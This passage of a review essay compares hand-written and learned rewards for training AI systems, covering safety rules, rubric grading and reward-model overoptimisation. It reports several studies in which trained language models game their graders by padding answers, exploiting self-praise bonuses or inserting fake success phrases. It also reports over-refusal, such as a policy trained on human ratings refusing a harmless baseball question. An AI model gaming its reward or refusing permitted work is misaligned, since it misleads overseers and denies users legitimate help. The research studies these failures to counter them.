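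In the main experiment, the researchers fitted the weights. A language model wrote four answers of different quality to each safety prompt, and the written rules ranked them. The fitting procedure penalises any pair in which the better answer scores less than 1 point above the worse one. In the example, the clean refusal scores only 0.83 above the judgmental one, so the procedure would change the weights to widen the gap. Each type of answer has about 20 weights, and fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. The weights are therefore learned, but from synthetic labels based on rules that people wrote.

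### Safety rules against human ratings

For the human-feedback baseline, annotators who knew the same policy rated four answers per prompt from 1 to 7, and a reward model learned from these ratings along with the usual helpfulness data. Both language models first learned to imitate ideal answers, which came from the annotators for one and from a language model for the other. They then trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm on the same safety prompts. Members of the research team judged the resulting answers without knowing which model had written each one.

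| Reward | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Helpfulness and written rules | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The policy trained on human ratings even refused to explain how to steal a base in baseball. The policy trained with written rules avoided most such refusals but gave some unsafe answers. Mu and colleagues summarise the result with an F1 score, which gives both kinds of error equal importance. The rule-trained policy scored 97.1 and the policy trained on human ratings scored 91.7. A company that considers unsafe answers much worse than needless refusals might still choose the human ratings. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chat logs, a separate safety classifier flagged 4.8% of the rule-trained policy's answers and 1.2% of the answers from the policy trained on human ratings.

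Heavier weights make the rules stricter. In tests on a smaller policy, hand-set weights ten times as large as those in the example gave 1.4% unsafe answers and 12.3% needless refusals, compared with 0.7% and 24.7% for human ratings. (The paper's table appears to have two column headings swapped, so the figures are read here in the way that agrees with its text.) The rules therefore gave about half as many needless refusals at similar safety. However, the automatic evaluation used the same grader and statements as the training reward, which favours the rules.

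The baseline's needless refusals are partly due to missing examples in its training data. The first policy trained on human ratings refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. Only about a third of the safe prompts in its training data included a refusal as an example of a bad answer, so the reward model had not learned to score refusals low. The researchers added refusals to the data and trained again, and the table shows the retrained policy. More careful data collection might have narrowed the gap further.

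### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) extends the idea from safety to ordinary requests. The language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a weighted checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from real chats. It saw answers of varying quality before writing each checklist, so that the items would cover likely failures. The same model then graded answers from 0 to 100 on each item. If a program could test an item exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, the program's result made up half of that item's score.

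A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction, and the researchers used each reward to choose the better one. For the checklist and each reward model, they kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest gap between the two answers' scores. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Every arm in the table used the same instructions, starting model and algorithm.

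| Source of the choices | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

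The title is too strong for these results. The checklist scores higher on the first three benchmarks, which test whether answers meet explicit constraints, but Skywork scores higher on the last two, which test general quality. Skywork leads by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval even after a correction for length. Jiang and colleagues' keyword formula had a similar pattern of strengths.

The last two rows give the clearest evidence for the written items. The same 72-billion-parameter model judged the answers in both rows, and the checklist raised every score by 3.4 to 8.0 points.

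*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also compared graders with and without written items, this time using reinforcement learning. It did not test a reward model trained on preferences, so its result is not direct evidence about preference labels. In one experiment, the researchers trained policies on 3,500 medical conversations and tested them on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers with rubrics written by physicians.

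| What the grader had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a language model | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a language model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

In every row, the grader gave one overall mark from 1 to 10. The best rubric beat the unaided grader by 12 points, but a reference answer alone accounted for nearly 8 of those points. HealthBench also scores with rubrics, which favours policies trained on them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions without that bias, the relative gain over the unaided grader was at most 7%.

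### Rules extracted from preference labels

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, derived the rules from preference labels. DeepSeek-R1 read 256 labelled pairs of answers, explained why the preferred answer was better, extracted rules from its reasoning and merged the duplicates. One rule is to "balance thoroughness with brevity". During training, a small grader checks each answer against the rules, and the system rescales the share of rules met and adds it to an ordinary reward model's score. These rules are a learned reward in readable form, like ICPL's code, because their content depends on the labels.

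With the same reward model and algorithm (GRPO), adding the rules raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 15.1% to 21.6%. The best baseline, which the researchers had tuned to control length, reached 16.8%. On the dataset that supplied the rules, the win rate against the starting model rose only from 75.9% to 77.2%.

People had also manually added a requirement that an answer be concise to satisfy a rule. Without this requirement and the rescaling, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 14.5%, slightly below that of the reward model alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from choices made outside the rule extraction. Wang and Xiong trained no policy on the rules alone, so the experiment supports adding rules to a reward model but does not test whether rules could replace it.

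### How policies exploit rubrics

Many rubric rewards use a weighted sum:

reward = weight of the items met ÷ weight of all items

With this formula, easy items can make up for a missed hard one. One rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' data grades answers about how much bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. It has two essential items (weight 1 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one about avoiding a pitfall (0.9), for a total of 5.3. An answer that meets every item except the safe first dose earns 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that gives that dose, explains it and warns about the pitfall, but shows no calculation, earns 2.6/5.3, or 0.49.

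In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training Qwen3-4B on such sums from medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Shortening its answers by 42% didn't help.

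The policy recovered about a third of the loss when the researchers changed only the formula, grouping the same items and giving credit only for complete groups. Their full method also cancels a group's credit for a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care. The policy trained with it scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still far below the untrained model. The damage varied by subject. Judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers but almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing.

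In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained two medical policies that differed only in the grader, then had three stronger models check the rubric items for which each policy had newly gained credit. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the share of these items that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical grading errors were accepting half of a two-part requirement or treating something implied as stated.

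A better grader can't fix an incomplete rubric. When the three models judged with the rubric, they chose the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B over its starting model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they chose the starting model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight was for including something and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal in every repeat of its medical experiment.

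Policies can also exploit a grader's biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a reward bonus for features such as particular words or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. When the bonus was for self-praise, the policy's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. The bonus was large, at 0.5, so the experiment shows what a strong bias can do but doesn't measure how biased ordinary graders are.

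The same behaviour appeared without a planted bonus in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict what a computer will return, such as the text a terminal prints after a command. A grader scores each prediction on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The policy began inserting phrases like "operation completed successfully" into its predictions to raise the score. The Qwen team combined the rubric with executable checks in a ratio of nine to one, because such phrases can't change the result of a check. They also told the grader to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fixed, and hid the policy's reasoning from it. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes two other remedies, dropping random rubric items at each training step and repairing the rubric before training starts.

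### What people write and what the grader decides

Written rules let developers state requirements that annotators might miss. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some annotators preferred answers that gave users at risk of self-harm an American hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. A rule can discourage all such answers. Rules are also quicker to revise, because a corrected grading prompt applies to all the data at once, while changing the instructions to annotators may mean discarding labels and collecting new ones. Mu and colleagues still had to label 518 answers by hand to test and improve their grading prompts.

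People can also inspect a rubric reward before training on it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers and scored them again. Mentioning an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, less than the change from a harmless paraphrase. These results showed that the reward favoured padding. Unlike a neural network, a rubric also shows which items or weights to change.

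The grader still has to interpret the written rules. Mu and colleagues' largest grader agreed with the researchers' own labels 93.6% of the time on average, but a much smaller one agreed only 43.8% of the time. The largest grader was 99.6% accurate at spotting threats, but only 82.9% accurate at the broader task of judging whether an answer fully complied with a request. For qualities that are harder to put into rules, such as an essay's overall coherence, Mu and colleagues suggest combining the rules with human preference labels.

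## What decides which reward does better

The table sets the main comparisons side by side. Its last column shows whether the outcome measure was independent of both rewards.

| Task | Written reward | Learned reward | Outcome measure | Did better | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | Game score | Preferences and demonstrations | Game score | Written, 7 games of 9 | No, it is the written reward |
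| Simulated backflip | One-line formula | 900 comparisons | Researchers' opinion | Learned | No, the same people gave the labels |
| Lunar Lander | Default or hand-tuned weights | Weights fitted to preferences | Landings on the pad | Default, then learned | Mostly, though the rewards include landing terms |
| Minecraft | Hits and distances | Video-trained model plus success bonus | Success rate | Written, on average | No, both rewards include success |
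| Four-legged walking | 13 style terms | 4.5 seconds of dog motion | Energy use | Learned | Yes |
| Copying a motion | Frame-by-frame tracking | Motion discriminator | Distance from the recording | Written, 18 motions of 20 | No, close to the written reward |
| City driving | Expert-tuned weights | Weights fitted to a driver | Similarity to that driver | Learned | No, the fitting aimed at it |
| Opening a drawer | Opening of the right drawer | General video model | Wrong drawer pulled open | Written | Yes |
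| 75 robot-arm tasks | Developers' dense rewards | Five progress models | Benchmark score | Written | Partly, the same developers wrote both |
| Four exploitable formulas | Flawed formula | New reward, or a correction | Hidden formula | Formula plus correction | No, it supplied the labels |
| Recommendations | Engagement | Engagement times predicted satisfaction | Survey answers | Learned | No, similar surveys trained it |
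| News summaries | Word overlap | Model fitted to ratings | Human ratings | Learned | Partly, similar ratings trained it |
| General instructions | BLEU | Reward model | Language-model judges | Learned, 4 starting models of 5 | Mostly, though judges may share its biases |
| Maths, easy to check | Answer checker | Reward model without the key | Answer checker | Written | No, close to the written reward |
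| Maths, hard to check | Answer checker | Reward model without the key | GPT-4o with the key | About level | Yes |
| Unsafe requests | Rules with fitted weights | Human safety ratings | Researchers' verdicts | Rules on refusals, ratings on safety | Partly, the same team wrote the rules |

In seven of the eight rows with a "no", the measure was closer to one of the two rewards, and that reward did better. The exception is Minecraft, where both rewards included success. In the three rows with a plain "yes", each kind of reward won once and the third comparison was about even. Many of the "no" results are still useful, since points are the right measure if the goal is to score points at Atari. But the number of wins in this table mostly reflects which measures were chosen, so the causes have to come from the details of the experiments.

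### Whether a program can check success

Written rewards did well on numerical mathematics and on simulated robot tasks, where a program can read the answer or the position of an object. Aggarwal and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether this matters, changing the mathematics problems while keeping the starting model and the verifiers the same. A strong language model used as a verifier beat the rules by 1.8 points when the answers were mostly numerical, and by 15.5 points when they included equations and matrices, which the rules often parsed incorrectly.

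The dog experiment counts against this explanation. A program can easily calculate a robot's energy use, but the written terms left it out, and the learned reward did better. A program checks only the parts of the goal that somebody thought to include. In NetHack, for example, a program checked whether the player had found the oracle, and a hallucinating character passed the check.

A correct check can also be useless for learning. An untrained robot arm, for example, learns almost nothing from a reward given only for success, because it hardly ever succeeds. For a programmed check to work as a reward, it has to cover the whole goal, and the policy has to pass it now and then.

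### Whether the labels cover what the policy does later

A reward model has to score behaviour that nobody has labelled. In the Atari game Pong, an agent whose reward model was trained only on labels from early play learned to rally endlessly. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied a less obvious version of the problem, in which the policy trained alongside the reward model does well but the learned reward can't be used to train another policy.

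In one experiment, researchers learned a reward for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from synthetic labels, then froze it and trained new policies on it from scratch. They kept the number of labels fixed and varied how long the original policy trained while the labels came in, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. When the original policy trained for longer, it performed better, but the new policies performed worse.

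The probable reason is that a well-trained policy produces mostly good clips. With 8 million steps, the labels mostly covered fast running and included little of the change from flailing to running. A new policy starts by flailing, so the reward model gives it poor guidance at that stage. With 1 million steps, the clips covered bad, middling and good movement more evenly. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they did not see the same pattern in small grid worlds.

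In one of those grid worlds, the learned reward failed in another way. The agent earns true reward for staying in the inner of two rooms, so the original policy rarely produced clips of the outer room. A single reward network sometimes gave squares in the outer room the highest reward, and some new policies earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks fixed this, because separately trained networks rarely make the same large error in the same place. The original policies did about equally well with one network or five, so testing only those policies would not have revealed the difference.

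This failure matters if developers want to reuse the reward for a new robot or a stronger algorithm, but not if they keep the policy and discard the reward. It did not occur in the traffic and pandemic tasks, where new policies did well on repaired rewards even with longer training.

Written rewards need no labels, but they have a similar weakness because their designers have seen or imagined only some kinds of behaviour. Most of Pan and colleagues' formulas looked sound on ordinary behaviour, but larger networks trained on over half of the formulas still learned unintended behaviour.

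### How hard training pushes on the reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a language model's score on a learned reward rises. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the results.

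The researchers then optimised against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. For best-of-n, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in true reward followed these curves:

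best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers and gives a gain of 1.25. With 60,000 answers, the gain falls to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the prediction held.

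Larger reward models and more labels led to higher true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Collecting four times as many labels helped, but training on the same labels four times didn't. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as answers move away from the labelled ones. For example, a reward model may learn from short answers that longer is better, and go on rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. Random error alone wouldn't cause a fall. If half the variation in a learned score is bell-shaped noise, half of any predicted gain is real, and more optimisation still helps. Over-optimisation therefore happens largely because strong optimisation produces answers unlike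 the labelled ones. Gao and colleagues' formula also implies that fresh labels should help. Covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add β × d × log k to the true reward, if the coefficients stay the same in every round.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak true reward changes with the number of labels, M, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. Their judge had 70 billion parameters, and their reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion. For each reward model, they tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true reward. This peak rose linearly with √(log M). On such a curve, increasing M from 600 to about 10,000 gives half the improvement of increasing it from 600 to 300,000.

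One explanation treats training as picking the best of many random draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the labels can't help choose among more than that. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N draws is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 3.7 for a thousand draws and only 5.3 for a million.

For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted about as well, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues added labels by adding new prompts, each with 300 pairs, so part of the gain may come from the variety of prompts. They have not yet tested human labels or full policy training.

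Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when quality is measured by win rates judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not remove the decline.

None of these experiments included a hand-specified reward, so they can't show which kind fails first. Written rewards fail too. In one case, longer training on a reward for word count made answers worse. The effect of policy size is unclear. Pan and colleagues' larger networks often exploited written formulas more, while a larger policy in Gao and colleagues' experiment gained less from training but peaked at about the same divergence. The tasks differ and Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, so the contrast may have nothing to do with whether the reward was written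 or learned. An answer checker that makes no mistakes is the only reward here that a policy can't exploit, which is a large part of why written rewards do better on tasks a program can check.

### Whether the reward gives partial credit

On the 75 robot-arm tasks, the developers' dense rewards, which give partial credit, averaged 67.0%, and their success-only rewards averaged 8.8%. Both are hand-specified, and the gap between them is larger than most gaps between hand-specified and learned rewards in the table. When a learned reward beats a success-only baseline, the reason may be that it gives partial credit, which an engineer could also have written by hand.

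*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why learned rewards often have partial credit built in. The explanation assumes that people judge clips by regret (how far each action fell short of the best one available), whereas the standard method assumes that they add up rewards.

When a car must reach a goal and the true reward is −1 for a step in any direction, that reward doesn't indicate which way to go. Raters who judge by regret prefer clips with fewer wasted moves, so a reward model fitted to their labels can end up giving 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, which counts the wasted step and the step needed to undo it. These values differ from the true reward, but they work very well for training because the best action always earns 0, every other action earns less, and the best policy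 stays the same.

Errors in the learned values can spoil this, because if the values around a closed loop add up to more than zero, the policy gains by repeating the loop forever. This resembles the repetitive behaviour in some Atari games, although Knox and colleagues worked with small simulated tasks and synthetic labels. Partial credit therefore helps a policy find the goal, but also gives it reward that it can collect without ever reaching the goal.

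*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes another ambiguity in preference labels. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two clips' total rewards, so adding the same number to every step doesn't change its predictions when the clips are equally long. In the example, adding 2 to every step turns the penalty of −1 into a bonus of +1. The best policy then avoids the goal and drives around forever, yet the labels fit both rewards equally well. Many experiments give every episode the same length, which removes the problem. A written reward doesn't have this ambiguity because someone chose the value of each step.

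### What raters can see and what they think the question is

People could see which of two backflips was more graceful, but not torque or how hard a robot was pressing on a patient's arm. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out errors caused by what judges can't see, because their simulated judge was right by definition.

Even fully informed raters don't closely follow the standard summed-reward formula. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* analyses 1,812 labels from 50 people who had first learned the exact reward for a delivery game. The summed-reward formula assigned people's actual choices an average probability of 54% (geometric mean), and the regret formula assigned them 57%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The regret formula predicts the choices better, but both leave most of the variation unexplained.

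This also affects experiments with synthetic labels. In their reward-repair work, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had the simulated judge compare whole runs because they did not trust the summed-reward formula on short clips. Comparing whole runs made it harder for the reward model to learn which steps had mattered.

If the formula doesn't fit the people, researchers can try to make the people fit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a follow-up revised in 2026, tried three ways of doing so in the delivery game:

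- They displayed each clip's total reward or regret on the screen, with about 40 people per group.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, with 10 people per group.
- They changed only the question, with 9 people per group. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The display and the teaching both moved labels clearly towards the intended rule. The question about outcomes had a small but significant effect, and the question about decisions had no significant effect. The learned rewards also improved in most cases. But labels from people who had learned to add up rewards fitted the summed-reward formula better and still produced a worse learned reward. The researchers attribute this to information that such labels can't convey, like the missing constant above.

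These results matter for every experiment with human raters, because everyone in the delivery game had learned the same reward and changing a few words in the question still changed their labels. *Residual Reward Models* showed volunteers each clip's total as a tie-breaker and asked them to avoid calling clips equal. This may make human labels on close pairs more like synthetic ones, although in some comparisons most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower total.

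### How much effort each side received

The backflip comparison used a formula from a single two-hour attempt, while Eureka searched through hundreds of formulas per task, so both comparisons partly measure how much effort went into finding a formula.

Participants in Muslimani and colleagues' Lunar Lander study put in roughly equal effort. Ten of the eleven chose dense rewards, with widely different weights for distance, tilt, crashes and safe landings. Those who could see how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices did far better than the rest with slightly fewer revisions, so feedback mattered more than effort. Similarly, Booth and colleagues found that most of the participants they examined had discarded a better reward than the one they submitted.

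Researchers sometimes put extra effort into the method they expect to lose. The delivery-game study collected a second batch of labels solely to help the summed-reward formula, which had done worse than random movement with the first batch alone. This made the regret formula's final lead smaller but more convincing. In most of the comparisons in the table, however, the researchers tuned their own method more carefully.

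### Benchmarks that hardly need a reward

Some benchmarks can't separate good rewards from bad ones. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied tasks in which a policy trains only on recorded behaviour. They replaced every reward in the recordings with zero, or with the average reward, and trained again. On 12 of 17 tasks, performance dropped little or not at all.

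| Task | True reward | Same average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping, medium-quality recordings | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| HalfCheetah running, expert recordings | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Medium-sized maze, random journeys | 135 | 31 | 35 |

On the second task, one version of a reward learned from preferences scored 176 on a scale where the true reward scores 100. This is weak evidence for learned rewards, because a control reward containing no information also beat the true reward on that task. The maze is a better test, and the same method scored 86 there.

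Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that training on recorded data with random rewards, or even with the true reward's sign reversed, often produced good policies. Offline algorithms avoid actions that lead outside the recorded data, because they can't predict the results. Recordings often stop when something goes wrong, so a policy that stays within the data for a long time is already behaving sensibly. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. The random rewards that improved a Qwen model's mathematics are a reason to use the same control with language models.

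On a benchmark like this, a poor learned reward can do damage that doesn't show up in the results, and a learned reward can appear to beat a good hand-specified one by luck.

### Measures, baselines and what gets published

Some results would reverse under another reasonable measure. In the safety experiment, the written rules do better if unsafe answers and needless refusals count equally. But if safe and unsafe requests are equally common, the human ratings do better when an unsafe answer counts as more than about four and a half times as bad as a needless refusal. The drawer result also depends on the measure, because success rates alone would not have shown the wrong-drawer failures.

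Hand-specified and learned rewards have both been tested against weak baselines. Event2Reward was compared only with a bare success check. The 75-task comparison used RoboReward outside its intended setting, and the reward networks that lost to GPT-4's code learned from whole episodes instead of short clips.

Selective publication also biases the evidence. The companies that tested recommenders, for instance, chose which results to report. A formula that works at the first attempt gives researchers little reason to write a paper, so published formulas probably fail more often than ordinary ones. For verifiers and text formulas, the incentive is reversed, because a simple program that matches an expensive reward model is worth publishing. The real-arm drawer study guarded against part of this bias by fixing its criterion before the first trial, which few of the other comparisons report doing.
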